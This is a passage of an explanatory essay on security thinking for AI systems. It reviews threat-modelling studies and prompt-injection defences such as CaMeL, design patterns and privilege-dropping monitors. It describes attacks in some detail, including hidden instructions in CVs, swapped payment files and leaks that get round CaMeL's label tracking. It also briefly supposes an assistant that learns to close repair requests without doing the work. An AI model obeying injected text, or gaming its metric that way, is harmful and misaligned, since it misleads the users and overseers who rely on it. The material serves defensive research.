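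The average team spent 25 person-hours, about half of it on writing up. It found 21 correct threats, reported 5 incorrect ones and overlooked 39. Precision averaged 0.81 and recall only 0.36. Excluding the write-up, teams found 1.8 correct threats an hour. In the third year, another 16 students analysed a version with more security features. They took almost three times as long, with a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.31.

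Teams varied widely around these averages. One found 53 threats and overlooked 2, while another found 8 and overlooked 52. Teams that spent longer did not find more. The students thought the method fairly easy and didn't seem to realise how much they had missed, so Shostack's fourth question, whether the team did a good job, is hard for the team itself to answer.

The recall figure may even overstate how many of an AI system's threats a team would find. The experts counted a threat as overlooked only if it was in the STRIDE checklists, applied to the publishing system and was missing from a team's report, so missing a threat outside the checklists could not lower the score. If somebody repeated the study with the recruitment assistant and the same checklists, a team could miss the hidden instructions in CVs and still get a perfect score.

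The exercise did improve the students' thinking. Before using STRIDE, all four teams in the third year assumed in their requirements that some mechanism for checking users' identities existed. Afterwards they specified hard-to-guess passwords, sessions that expire and monitoring of suspicious login attempts.

Stevens, Votipka and colleagues (2018), in *The Battle for New York*, taught a different method, Center of Gravity, to professionals at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. The method began as a military strategy. Each participant identifies the asset their objective most depends on, lists what that asset needs to work, considers what could take those things away, and writes a plan to prevent it. The 25 volunteers, 37% of the organisation's staff, had an hour of training and then applied the method to their own jobs in an average of 37 minutes.

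Together the participants proposed 147 defensive measures. By their own account, 33% of these were new, 31% improved on existing defences and the rest were already in place. Two senior managers judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats they described and 16 were detailed enough to carry out immediately. After a month, 20 participants were still using the method regularly. Over 120 days, the measures the organisation adopted blocked 541 intrusion attempts, prevented the hijacking of five privileged accounts and led to the repair of three vulnerable web servers.

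This is better evidence of practical value than a count of threats, and the time required was modest. But the study had no control group, so nobody knows how many of these measures the staff would have introduced anyway, perhaps after an hour discussing their work without any method. It also didn't measure how many threats the participants missed. The organisation was new to threat modelling, and one that already used it might gain less.

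The evidence is thinner for AI systems. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied the three methods to the German company's system themselves and did not report how long each took. Seven of the company's developers then read the results and rated the methods. They preferred the only one that came with a software tool, and one developer wrote, "Prompt injection was a real eye-opener." They also wanted templates, short training sessions and a connection to the ticketing system they use to assign work. These are first impressions from people who had not used the methods, but they suggest that even a method with large gaps can teach developers something.

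### Threat models drafted by language models

A language model might be a useful assistant if people overlook nearly two-thirds of the threats on a checklist. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two programs whose developers had deliberately included flaws for training purposes. AzureGoat has 7 known flaws, and VulnBank, an imitation bank with an AI customer-support feature, has 63. The researchers compared ThreMoLIA, their own GPT-5-based tool, with Microsoft's STRIDE-based tool. An expert counted a flaw as covered if at least one threat in the output described it or the condition that made it exploitable.

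| Tool and material supplied | AzureGoat flaws covered | VulnBank flaws covered |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's tool, diagrams and descriptions | 4 of 7 | 35 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, diagrams and descriptions | 7 of 7 | 46 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, first set of extra documents | – | 54 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, further documents | – | 52 of 63 |
| ThreMoLIA, last two results combined | – | 58 of 63 |

At its best, ThreMoLIA covered 65 of the 70 flaws. Microsoft's tool covered 39 and missed all 10 flaws in the AI feature. The second row is the fairer comparison because both tools had the same material. There, ThreMoLIA's lead on VulnBank fell from 23 flaws to 11, and even that lead came from repeated runs, while Microsoft's tool ran once.

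The scoring also favours a tool that produces a long list. Adamov and colleagues did not penalise threats that matched no known flaw, since these may still be valid. That is reasonable, but somebody has to read them, and the study measured neither precision nor the time analysts spent. The two programs may also have been in GPT-5's training data. The researchers renamed them to reduce this risk, but a model might still recognise a familiar design.

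Other tests are less encouraging. *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) compared 56 threat models from six tools with the work of human novices and experts on two systems that use biometric authentication. The tools' threats somewhat resembled the human ones, but overall performance was low, and the tools were particularly poor at finding the threats that experts found. *Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* tested models on 24 system descriptions with 745 known threats. The models worked quickly and suggested some plausible threats outside that list, but their output lacked an expert's depth and reliability.

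Language models also make mistakes when sorting threats. In *LLMs' Suitability for Network Security* (2025), five models assigned threats to 5G telephone networks to the STRIDE categories, and the highest accuracy was 72%. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested 52 configurations of eight models on a similar task. Larger models generally did better, but not consistently, and not by enough to make them reliable. A wrong category does little harm if the team still deals with the threat, but it matters more if the team uses the categories to choose defences.

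Adamov and colleagues' results may differ from those of Mollaeefar and colleagues partly because the kinds of threat were different. Deliberately vulnerable programs contain textbook flaws so that students can learn to recognise them, and language models are trained on text that describes those flaws. Experts also find threats that depend on the details of one organisation. Given a description of the recruitment assistant, a current model would probably list hidden instructions in CVs as a threat within seconds. It would be very unlikely to list the recruitment agency as a possible threat unless somebody had told it how the firm finds its candidates.

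## Designs that do not depend on predicting the attack

A team that can't list every attack can still design a system in which whole groups of attacks can't succeed. The recruitment firm did this when it removed the assistant's access to staff records, so no wording in a CV could make it reveal a salary from those records. Yudkowsky treats such decisions as what separates the security mindset from ordinary paranoia. His main example in the MIRI dialogue is a file of passwords.

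### The password file

The simplest way for a computer to check its users' passwords is to keep them all in a file. A programmer with ordinary paranoia imagines someone reading the file, so they hide it in a protected part of the disk and might also encrypt it. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a password, so it must store the key somewhere, and an attacker can look for the key. Both measures assume that some part of the disk will stay unreadable.

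Someone with the security mindset would rather not need that assumption. The computer can store a one-way hash of each password, a number that is easy to calculate from the password but practically impossible to turn back into it. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file gets only hashes, which don't work as passwords. The attacker also can't make the computer decrypt the passwords, because it has no way to do so.

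Even when passwords are hashed, an attacker who has the file can hash common passwords, such as "password", and look for matches. Programmers therefore add a salt, a random value that differs for each user, before hashing. Without salts, an attacker could hash a billion likely passwords once and compare the results with every account. Salting forces the attacker to repeat those billion calculations for each account, for a total of 10¹⁵ across a million accounts. Yudkowsky would still make the file hard to read, in case somebody finds a flaw in the hash function, but only as a second line of defence.

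### Why seven keys are not much better than two

A character in the dialogue argues that encryption helps because the attacker now has to steal two things instead of one. The security expert asks why she doesn't encrypt the key as well, and keep going until there are seven keys hidden in seven places. The thefts are not independent, because an attacker who has found two of the keys has probably found a way to read the whole disk, including the other five keys.

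Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of finding any one key. If the keys were independent, the chance of finding all k of them would be 0.1ᵏ. Suppose there is also a chance s that a single flaw exposes the whole disk. The attacker's chance is then

s + (1 − s) × 0.1ᵏ

The third column of the table uses s = 1%. In the last column, s starts at 1% and rises by 0.2 percentage points with each extra key, because hiding a key adds code that might contain the flaw.

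| Keys | Independent keys | Shared flaw, 1% | Shared flaw, rising with each key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| 7 | 0.00001% | 1.0% | 2.2% |

With seven keys and a fixed 1% chance of a shared flaw, the risk is 100,000 times higher than it would be if the keys failed independently. If the extra code also adds risk, seven keys are no better than two.

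Yudkowsky accepts extra layers as insurance, as long as they don't make the system harder to understand, but he wants one line of defence that should hold on its own. He expects that an intern at the US National Security Agency would break a stack of twenty amateur ciphers in an afternoon, even if its designer thinks an attacker is unlikely to break them all. Similar doubts apply when one language model screens text for another. The attacker has to fool both models, but wording that fools one may well fool the other.

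### Denylists and allowlists

A denylist blocks the items on it and allows everything else, while an allowlist allows only the items on it. *Security Mindset* (2022), by the pseudonymous security practitioner elspood, gives an example of how denylists fail. Elspood tested one organisation's software every year and each time reported the same cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker submit text that other visitors' browsers run as code. The organisation responded to each report with a more complicated filter for the latest attack, and elspood then found another attack that got past it.

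The proper fix was to encode the output. Before a website displays a visitor's text, it replaces each character that has a special meaning to the browser with a code that displays that character. The right code depends on where the text will appear, since a character that is harmless in a paragraph may be dangerous inside a link. The website doesn't have to determine whether the text is an attack, because the browser displays all of the text instead of running any of it as code.

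An allowlist blocks a newly invented attack by default, whereas a denylist lets it through. Yudkowsky recommends allowlists for advanced AI systems. Such a system could use only methods its operator has approved, so nobody would have to forbid a dangerous method in time to stop it.

An allowlist also blocks legitimate requests that nobody thought of. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes a furniture shop's chatbot that answers only requests similar to those on an approved list, so a customer with a reasonable but unexpected question would get no answer.

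Elspood calls denylists useless but recommends making them anyway. The software industry tried many bad filters against cross-site scripting before most developers understood that the fix was to encode output instead of filtering input, and one more example may lead somebody to make that change. A reader objected that a few people knew the fix from the beginning. Elspood replied that even they took a while to define the different contexts precisely enough to cover every case. There may also be no better option for some flaws. Elspood spent years looking for ways to make whole classes of vulnerability impossible, and found scalable ones for only about 80% of those in web applications.

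### Lowering a model's privileges

Developers have no equivalent of output encoding for prompts, so the corresponding designs for AI limit what a model can do after reading untrusted text. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. The rule comes from an online discussion between Simon Willison, who writes about AI security, and Baibhav Bista.

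Under this rule, a stranger's email can enter the prompt, but the software around the model then blocks every tool that a stranger shouldn't be able to use, such as one that reads the user's files. The email's author gains no new access, whatever the email contains, provided the software identifies who wrote the text and enforces the limit. The drawback is that the assistant can't check the user's private calendar to answer a stranger's question about a meeting. David C does not estimate how many useful tasks the rule would exclude.

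*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves a guarantee for a similar design. The agent makes a plan before it reads anything untrusted, and a conventional program, the monitor, allows or refuses each tool call. When the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor permanently withdraws every tool that an injection could use.

The proof needs a definition of security that allows useful work. A strict definition would require that nothing an attacker receives depends on the user's private data, which would rule out an assistant whose job is to tell people when its user is free. Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if an attacker can't use an injection to learn anything about the user's data that no input to the imaginary agent would reveal. Under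 this definition, an email that tricks the assistant into sending the user's calendar to someone who could have got it with an ordinary meeting request doesn't cause a leak, but one that also obtains a password-reset code does.

Dongol proved that withdrawing the tools makes every plan relatively secure, and checked the proof in Isabelle/HOL. The result covers attackers who see the content and order of the agent's messages but not their timing. It assumes that each injection triggers only one tool call, and that the moment when the model obeys does not depend on the secret data.

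The monitor has to withdraw the tools before the untrusted text arrives. If an agent reads an email, then a secret, and only then loses the ability to send messages, an injection in the email can make it send the secret first. Asking the user for permission can fail similarly. If the user approves a reply but the approval lets the agent send any one message, an injection can make the agent use it to send private data before the reply. Approving the exact text prevents this, although an attacker who sees when messages arrive may still learn something from the timing.

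The guarantee covers only leaks, so it does not rule out an injection that deletes the user's files. If the imaginary agent would confirm or deny one guess at a secret, the definition also counts an injection that reveals the whole secret as relatively secure. Dongol offers a stricter definition for such cases. Dongol did not measure how many tasks the design prevents, but an agent under it could not reply to an email after reading it. A monitor that refused every call would also meet the definition.

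### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a similar principle. Once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six ways to ensure this.

| Pattern | How untrusted text enters | What the text cannot do | Remaining weakness or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Influence the model's choice | The agent can do only what is on the list |
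| Plan, then execute | The agent reads it after fixing a list of tool calls | Add a tool call to the plan | It can change what a call contains, such as the text of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns, for example, only yes or no | Affect how the agent treats other documents | A document can misrepresent itself |
| Dual LLM | A quarantined model without tools reads it, and a privileged model handles the result only as a placeholder | Reach the model that controls the tools | The quarantined model can return false values |
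| Code, then execute | Quarantined models read it when a program written in advance calls them | Change the program | False values can pass through the program |
| Context minimisation | The model turns a user's prompt into a database query, and the software then deletes the prompt | Give the model instructions when it writes the answer | The user can still manipulate the query |

The team applied these patterns to ten imagined products and discussed the drawbacks but did not measure them. One product screens CVs. With map-reduce, a separate model scores each CV, and a conventional program then ranks the scores. A candidate can still hide a line in their CV that raises their own score, but a line telling the assistant to reject anyone who has worked for a certain company has no effect on the other candidates.

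How much a fixed plan protects depends on the tools in it. An assistant that is tidying a folder may need only commands to find and move files. An injection could still make it find confidential files and move them to a public network drive.

### CaMeL and its successors

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, is the best-known example of the code-then-execute pattern. A privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a program to carry it out. When the program needs information from an email or a web page, a quarantined model extracts it. CaMeL labels data by source and checks the labels against a security policy before a tool can use the data. Such a policy could stop the thief who replaced the supplier's account number on an invoice, because the number came from an untrusted document, but it would also block payment of an honest invoice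 for the same reason.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (*The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026) found two gaps in CaMeL's label tracking. In a simplified example, a program could set a variable `rich` to true, then change it to false if the user's secret bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the program skips the change, so CaMeL never marks the variable as secret. The program can then email an outsider whenever `rich` is true, which reveals that the balance is high.

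The other gap is in error handling. When a program fails, CaMeL tries again, but the retry loop is outside the part of the system that tracks labels. An attacker can learn one bit of a secret from whether the policy blocked an attempt, and could recover the whole secret by repeating the process.

Garby and colleagues also measured how much CaMeL's policies hurt performance on the banking tasks in AgentDojo. They ran each of the 16 tasks three times without an attack, and then with each of nine attacks. The table also includes Randori, an agent they wrote in their own programming language, LLMbda. Some CaMeL runs with attacks did not finish, so the totals differ.

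| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 67% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 71% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 38% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 38% | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75% | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 65% | 0 of 432 |

Most of the attacks failed even with CaMeL's policies off. In two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attacker needed a tool call that a program written for the user's request would never contain. The policies stopped the few attacks that still succeeded, but they also prevented nearly half of the tasks that CaMeL could otherwise complete. With only 16 tasks, each completion rate is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way. The attacks came from the benchmark itself, so an adaptive attacker might have done better.

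In LLMbda, every value carries a label that each step of a program passes on. Garby and colleagues used the proof checker Lean to verify that secrets can't influence public outputs, except by affecting whether a program finishes. Randori avoids CaMeL's problem with retries by refining its program on a simulation of the bank and running it on the real accounts only once the program works.

Randori completes more tasks than CaMeL with policies partly because the model can mark certain untrusted values as trusted when it writes the program, before it has read anything untrusted. Without this ability, the share of tasks completed with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 65% to 54%. Both successful attacks exploited this ability. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described there, and the attacker had replaced the file with a different payment request.

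*SPA* (2026) extends this approach to agents that store data between requests. The stored data keeps its labels, and the planning model never reads it, so an injection in that data can't change the plan for a later request.

### When untrusted text has to decide the next step

A plan made in advance can't include a step that the agent discovers along the way. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan. An agent asked to pay a particular bill can predict that it will read the file and send the money. But an agent buying something online may reach a checkout page with an instruction to log in first, and it can't finish without following this instruction from a third party.

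AgentDyn has 60 tasks in which the agent must change its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The tasks involve shopping, managing software projects and everyday errands, and take seven steps on average, about twice as many as in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues found that agents completed far fewer tasks with defences that depend on an initial plan, including CaMeL. The detectors ProtectAI and PIGuard reduced task completion almost to zero because they often misclassified helpful instructions as attacks.

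*Environment Steering* (Summers, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) tested nine defences on the same benchmark with Qwen3 235B. Six, including CaMeL, stopped most attacks, but the model completed few tasks. With the other three, it completed many tasks, but they stopped few attacks. With the paper's own method, the model completed 61% of tasks and no attacks succeeded.

Their method checks where the values in each tool call came from but lets the agent take steps in any order. Suppose a user asks an agent to buy the same shirt again. The agent finds the shirt in the order history, then opens the user's email for a verification code and reads an advertisement instructing it to buy diet pills too. A rule for this task requires the product number to come from the order history, so a conventional program blocks the agent from buying the pills. The program also shows the agent which rule it broke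 and where to find a valid product number.

This explanation greatly affected how many tasks the agent completed. Compared with no defence, task completion fell by 36.2% when the software stopped the agent at its first violation and by 10.5% with a general warning, but rose by 6.5% with the specific explanation. Almost no attacks succeeded in any of the three versions.

The result is promising but not a guarantee. A language model wrote the rules for each task, with some manual checking, and on one benchmark the rules were so strict that they blocked legitimate actions. Summers and colleagues also tested only one standard attack. In AgentDyn, the information an agent needs and the injection are sometimes in the same document, so a rule about sources can't separate them. The team asked a language model whether the text in these cases contained instructions for the agent, and an adaptive attacker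 could try to fool that model.

### Harms that need no special privilege

Restricting a system's tools doesn't help when the attacker only needs to manipulate its normal output. For example, an attacker can still get a recruitment assistant with no tools to give a weak candidate a high score.

The replaced payment file is a similar case, because the user has delegated the decision to whoever controls the file. CaMeL's threat model excludes it. Garby and colleagues see it as a limit of defences based on tracking information, since the agent would have to notice that the request itself looks suspicious. The remaining options are less certain. A person can check the result, or the user can ask the agent to pay only accounts on an approved list.

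Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees as long as they rely on current kinds of language model. They recommend building agents for specific applications, where developers can decide in advance which actions untrusted text may influence.

### Whether anyone can prove that a system is secure

Elspood argued that AI safety would require formal proofs, but called such proofs "provably impossible" in a heading, because of the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A perfect security checker would face the same obstacle, since if a program leaks a password only after finishing a long calculation, the checker would have to determine whether the calculation ever ends.

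A commenter replied that this rules out only a checker that always gives a definite answer. A checker could approve some programs, reject others for a stated reason, and mark the rest as undecided. The developer of an undecided program can rewrite it until the checker approves it, for instance by putting a time limit on the long calculation or removing the program's access to the password.

Elspood largely accepted this. Elspood and the commenter agreed that no checker can handle every program, but that people can probably design systems whose important properties a program can check, if those properties can be defined formally. They still differed on how practical this was. The commenter expected provably correct software to become a reality, but admitted that progress had been frustratingly slow. After the discovery of Spectre and Meltdown, two attacks that extract secrets from processors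 through side effects such as timing, the commenter had tried to find a way to prove that software has no such leaks, but had made little progress.

The recent proofs about agents support the commenter. Dongol's definition of relative security comes from research on Spectre. The proofs and counterexamples for 25 small agents, together with the theory behind them, take about 31,600 lines. Like Dullien's proof for his password server, they cover systems that their author designed with a proof in mind. Dongol, like Garby and colleagues, proved what the software around a language model allows even when the model obeys an attacker, so neither had to prove that the model behaves well.

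Elspood's condition about formal definitions is harder to meet. A developer can define "this tool receives no untrusted data", but nobody has a comparable definition of a fair score for a CV. A proof also applies only to systems that meet its assumptions. Dongol's theorem requires that attackers can't write to the sources the agent trusts. Many calendars accept invitations from strangers, and an agent that trusts such a calendar loses the guarantee.

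## How people are taught to switch between the two views

A person doesn't need mathematics to notice that strangers can add entries to a calendar that an agent trusts. They only need to ask who else can write to it, but the people best placed to ask are usually busy making the agent book meetings. Schneier speculated in *The Security Mindset* that the habit of asking such questions was harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking, and researchers have since tried to find out what the habit consists of.

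### What people with the security mindset describe

*The security mindset* (Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified as having this mindset. Based on the interviews, it divides the mindset into monitoring for anomalies, investigating them to find flaws, and evaluating how much those flaws matter.

Suppose a gym opens its door to anyone who types the last four digits of a member's phone number. A visitor who is monitoring notices that this is an odd way to guard a door. She investigates and discovers that the keypad allows unlimited guesses. If the gym has 2,000 members, nearly one random guess in five will work. She then evaluates the flaw, which hardly matters if it only gives strangers a free workout, but does matter if the same digits also open the lockers.

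Noticing, investigating and evaluating flaws develop in different ways. Participants said they noticed flaws automatically, and most said that natural curiosity made them investigate further. Evaluating probably depends more on experience, since the visitor can't judge the flaw without knowing what else the gym uses the digits for. A course that trains people to notice more flaws may therefore leave them no better at deciding which ones to report.

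Participants mostly liked having the security mindset, but said it also strained their mental health, caused tension at work and damaged personal relationships. Schneier made light of the compulsion to think this way in his essay, writing that security people "just can't help it", and one reader asked to use Schneier as a reference when his wife looked at him strangely.

Schoenmakers and colleagues interviewed only people who believed they had the security mindset. Without a comparison group, the interviews can't show whether these people find more flaws than their coworkers do.

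### One mindset or several

Critics of the security mindset as a concept see little evidence that any single attitude lets people think like an attacker. They would replace the concept with several attitudes, each tied to a role in developing a system, and plan courses around those roles.

TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Mindset* (2009) similarly distinguishes people who plan for attacks and resist them, people who detect and respond to them, and people who can think like attackers to help defenders. Its author believed that all three mindsets could be taught and that the detection mindset was the rarest. When his employer gave him a laptop, he wondered how he could tell if someone had taken control of it.

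The designer of an agent that reads email might ask which tools a stranger's message could get it to use. The person who runs the agent needs to ask what the logs would look like if it had already obeyed such a message. Someone could be good at answering one of these questions and never think to ask the other.

If the security mindset is one general habit, practice on gym doors should help people who build AI agents. If it is several habits, developers might learn more from attacking the kind of system they build. It is hard to tell which is right because researchers know little about how attackers think in practice. *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), an interview study of offensive security professionals, points out that earlier research on bug reports recorded which data people used but not why they had examined a particular log file. It also notes that different kinds of security testing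 might produce different mindsets.

### What developers overlook when nobody asks

In 2017, Alena Naiakshina and colleagues at the University of Bonn asked 20 computer science students to write website code that registers users and stores their passwords. They told half the students to store the passwords securely. None of the others stored them securely, although hashing and salting had been standard advice for decades.

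A common explanation was that the students would have taken more care if they had been working for a company. The researchers later hired freelance programmers online for a similar task. The freelancers also tended to leave passwords unprotected unless someone asked for security, and some who tried to protect them used outdated methods.

A website that stores passwords as plain text passes every ordinary test, so nothing reminds the programmer that a step is missing. An explicit requirement helps only if whoever writes it already knows about the problem. For example, someone would have to see the danger in invitations from strangers before telling the developer of a scheduling agent to guard against them.

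Developers' attitudes to security form early. *I Don't Know Too Much About It* (2021) interviewed computer science students, from undergraduates to doctoral candidates, about hackers, their own code and their personal security habits. The students' views already resembled those that earlier studies had found among professional developers. They disagreed about who was responsible for security, and they tended to trust other people's code because it let them build things quickly.

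*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), by Boenisch and colleagues, reports generally low security awareness among 83 machine learning practitioners. They tended to worry more about conventional threats, such as stolen computing resources, than about attacks on models. These priorities may be reasonable for some companies, so a lack of concern about attacks on models isn't always an oversight.

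Six of the 14 practitioners interviewed for *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021) had some background in security. Interviewees often confused attacks on machine learning with ordinary security problems, but they thought about the whole system around a model, while much academic research focused on the model alone. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) criticises researchers for the same narrow focus. It adds that practitioners who know about the risks struggle to judge whether their own systems are secure, partly because universities still teach little about the subject.

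Better teaching would remove only some of the obstacles. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and data engineers to find out why companies leave known defences unused. The participants had little training, got little encouragement from their employers, and had trouble estimating their own risk. Their organisations also rewarded other goals. A developer who takes a security course may change nothing afterwards if their manager cares only about the release date.

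*Understanding phishing discussions on stack overflow and information security stack exchange* gives a more favourable picture of developers, concluding that those in the discussions question assumptions and think adversarially. However, people who discuss phishing already have an attacker in mind. They are in much the same position as the students whom Naiakshina and colleagues told to store passwords securely. The same developers might forget about attackers when writing a registration page.

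### Practice on everyday things

Schneier wrote his essay about a University of Washington course, CSE 484, in which Tadayoshi Kohno tried to teach undergraduates the security mindset. Students published security reviews of things they came across, including smart pill boxes, traffic lights, safe deposit boxes and the locks on their dormitory rooms. In each review, they identified what was worth protecting, who might attack it and how, and what the owner could do about it. The story of the car dealership that handed over keys to anyone who gave the right surname came from one of these reviews.

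Schneier thought a student's mistakes about liability or insurance mattered little, because students can learn that expertise later. He wanted them to notice the lax procedure and question it. He also suggested looking for ways to obey the letter of a law while defeating its purpose, or asking what an unscrupulous author could have done with an article. He offered the students' posts as evidence that the course was working but had no measurements.

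Carleton College's *Practicing your security mindset* turns Schneier's essay into a small assignment. Students post one observation in a shared channel before the mid-term break and another before the end of the course, and get three points for each. A sentence or two is usually enough. Students earn the points for posting rather than for finding a serious flaw. This makes sense for a habit that needs practice, but the marks are weak evidence of how well anyone has learned it.

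Other teachers make students break a rule themselves. Wolff (2018), a professor of cybersecurity policy, argued in the *New York Times* that educators should teach rules and also encourage students to find ways around them. In 2011 two American instructors, Gregory Conti and James Caroland, described an exam with this aim. Students had to write the first 100 digits of pi from memory, with too little notice to learn them. The instructors told the students to cheat and said that anyone they caught would fail.

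The instructors caught no one cheating. One student wrote out the digits beforehand on a blank sheet of paper and could hand it in because the instructors had not provided official exam paper. Another learned the first ten digits and made up the other 90, correctly assuming that nobody would check them all. Both students looked for flaws in how the exam worked, as someone taking the attacker's view would. But the exercise gave them permission and a reason to cheat, so it doesn't show that they would look for such flaws in a system they had built themselves.

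*Security Mindset Fundamentals and Second Language Learning* also acknowledges disagreement about whether the mindset can be taught directly or only fostered. It suggests introducing schoolchildren to security thinking in foreign-language lessons, partly through features of language.

### Three abuser stories for every user story

Software teams often describe a new feature in a user story, a sentence that says who wants it and why. The security practitioner elspood asked teams to write at least three abuser stories for each user story, each describing a way to misuse the feature. In *Security Mindset*, elspood suggests looking at boundary conditions, such as an order for 2⁶⁴ + 1 items, at invalid input, such as a payment of −$100, and at known forms of attack.

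Suppose a housing association is building an assistant that books repairs after reading tenants' messages and photographs. The user story is "As a tenant, I want to report a leak by message, so that I don't have to wait on the phone." The team might write these abuser stories.

| Prompt | Abuser story | Assumption it exposes | Possible change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary condition | A tenant sends 300 messages about one leak, and the assistant books 300 visits | Each message reports a new problem | Allow one open booking per fault in each flat |
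| Invalid input | A tenant's former partner gives her address and books a plumber for six every morning | The person writing lives at the address | Confirm bookings through the phone number on file |
| Known attack | A photograph of a dripping tap contains small text telling the assistant to treat it as an emergency | A photograph only shows the fault | Have a person approve emergency visits |

The second story requires no knowledge of AI, and a team worried about prompt injection might never think of it. It also shows why the third column is useful. If the team only blocked bookings at six in the morning, the former partner could choose seven instead.

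All three stories involve a person who misuses the feature. If the developers later train the assistant to close as many requests as possible within a day, it may learn to close a request before the plumber has fixed the leak. None of the stories covers this risk. The team could add a fourth prompt for AI features: "How might the assistant get a good score without doing the job?"

Elspood doesn't say how many flaws the rule uncovered. A tired team could also satisfy the rule with three trivial stories, so somebody needs to read them critically.

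### Security champions

Elspood found it difficult to develop the mindset in most software engineers. But a team's chances improved greatly if one or two of its members became "champions" who paid particular attention to security.

A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose each of eight engineers independently has a 5% chance of noticing a particular flaw. The chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. If one engineer becomes a champion and has a 50% chance of noticing it, the team's chance rises to 65%. Doubling every engineer's chance to 10% would raise the team's chance to only 57%, and would probably take more training.

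But the team comes to depend on the champion. When the champion is on holiday, the chance drops to 30%, and colleagues who expect the champion to catch everything may pay less attention. The Threat Modeling Manifesto makes a similar objection to heroes. It seems sensible to have the champion ask questions in other people's design meetings, so that colleagues get practice too.

### Card games

In Elevation of Privilege, a card game that Shostack created at Microsoft, developers look for threats to a system they are building. The deck has a suit for each of the six kinds of threat in STRIDE. The players put a diagram of their system on the table, deal the cards and take turns playing them. A player scores a point by explaining how the threat on the card could affect the system. The highest card in a round earns another point.

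One card describes an attacker who can try one password after another with nothing to slow them down. Someone analysing the gym door could play it and point to the keypad. The aces have no specific threat on them, and a player who holds one gets credit for inventing a threat that is not on the other cards. The game also makes criticism more comfortable, because a junior developer can blame the card for raising a problem with a senior colleague's design.

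Kohno and colleagues made a different card game, Control-Alt-Hack, in which players are professional hackers. It is meant to change how people see computer security, not to analyse a particular system. The group collected feedback from 14 teachers who had used it in class. Eleven said it had increased their students' awareness of security as a complex and interesting field, and ten said they would use it again. These opinions are encouraging, but they don't show that the students became better at finding flaws.

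### Capture-the-flag and prompt-injection contests

In a capture-the-flag contest, players attack deliberately vulnerable systems to retrieve hidden pieces of text called flags. Some contests also give each team copies of the same programs to defend, so players repair their own copies while attacking everyone else's. Flags are a convenient way to measure skill because a player either has a flag or doesn't.

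The contests give players a lot of practice in investigating, but less in the other two parts of the mindset. Players don't have to notice that something might be wrong, because the organisers have promised them a flaw. They also don't have to decide whether the flaw matters, because the organisers have assigned it points. A developer looking at a finished booking form isn't told whether it has a flaw or how much that flaw would matter.

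Prompt-injection contests apply the same idea to language models. In LLMail-Inject, a Microsoft contest that ended in early 2025, players wrote emails to a simulated assistant and tried to make it send a message of their choosing. The 839 participants submitted more than 200,000 different attacks. A larger public competition that year tested 22 AI agents in 44 scenarios. Andy Zou and colleagues reported that participants made 1.8 million attempts and got the agents to break their own rules more than 60,000 times, or about once in every 30 attempts.

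Participants see how the system responds and adjust their next attempt, so they learn what an adaptive attack is by carrying one out. A developer who gets past a filter in an afternoon is likely to trust filters less. But these totals measure how vulnerable the agents were. To measure what participants learned, the organisers would have to compare each person's ability before and after the contest and account for dropouts, since beginners who fail are more likely to give up.

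### Building first and attacking afterwards

In a rotation, the same people take turns building and attacking. A developer might spend a month on the red team attacking other groups' products, then return to building. After seeing a careful colleague's work fail, the developer may look at their own work differently. A red team member who spends a month building has to ship a feature on time and learns which recommendations are practical.

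The University of Maryland's Build It, Break It, Fix It contest lets teams practise both views within a few weeks. Teams first write a program to a specification, and the organisers score it for correctness and speed. Teams then attack one another's programs, and builders can repair the flaws found. In the three contests held in 2015, which had 116 teams, those that had also built a successful program were significantly better at finding security bugs in other teams' programs.

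That measures skill, but it doesn't prove that building taught anyone to attack. Good programmers may be better at both building and attacking. In a stronger test, researchers would choose at random which teams built something before attacking.

Daniel Votipka and his colleagues later analysed 94 programs from these contests. They found simple mistakes in only 21% of them, while in 78% the programmers had misunderstood a security concept. All the programmers knew that other teams would attack their work, so they didn't share the blind spot of the students who forgot about passwords. Someone can expect attacks and still choose the wrong defence, which is a reason to teach technical knowledge along with the mindset.

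### Whether training improves the skill

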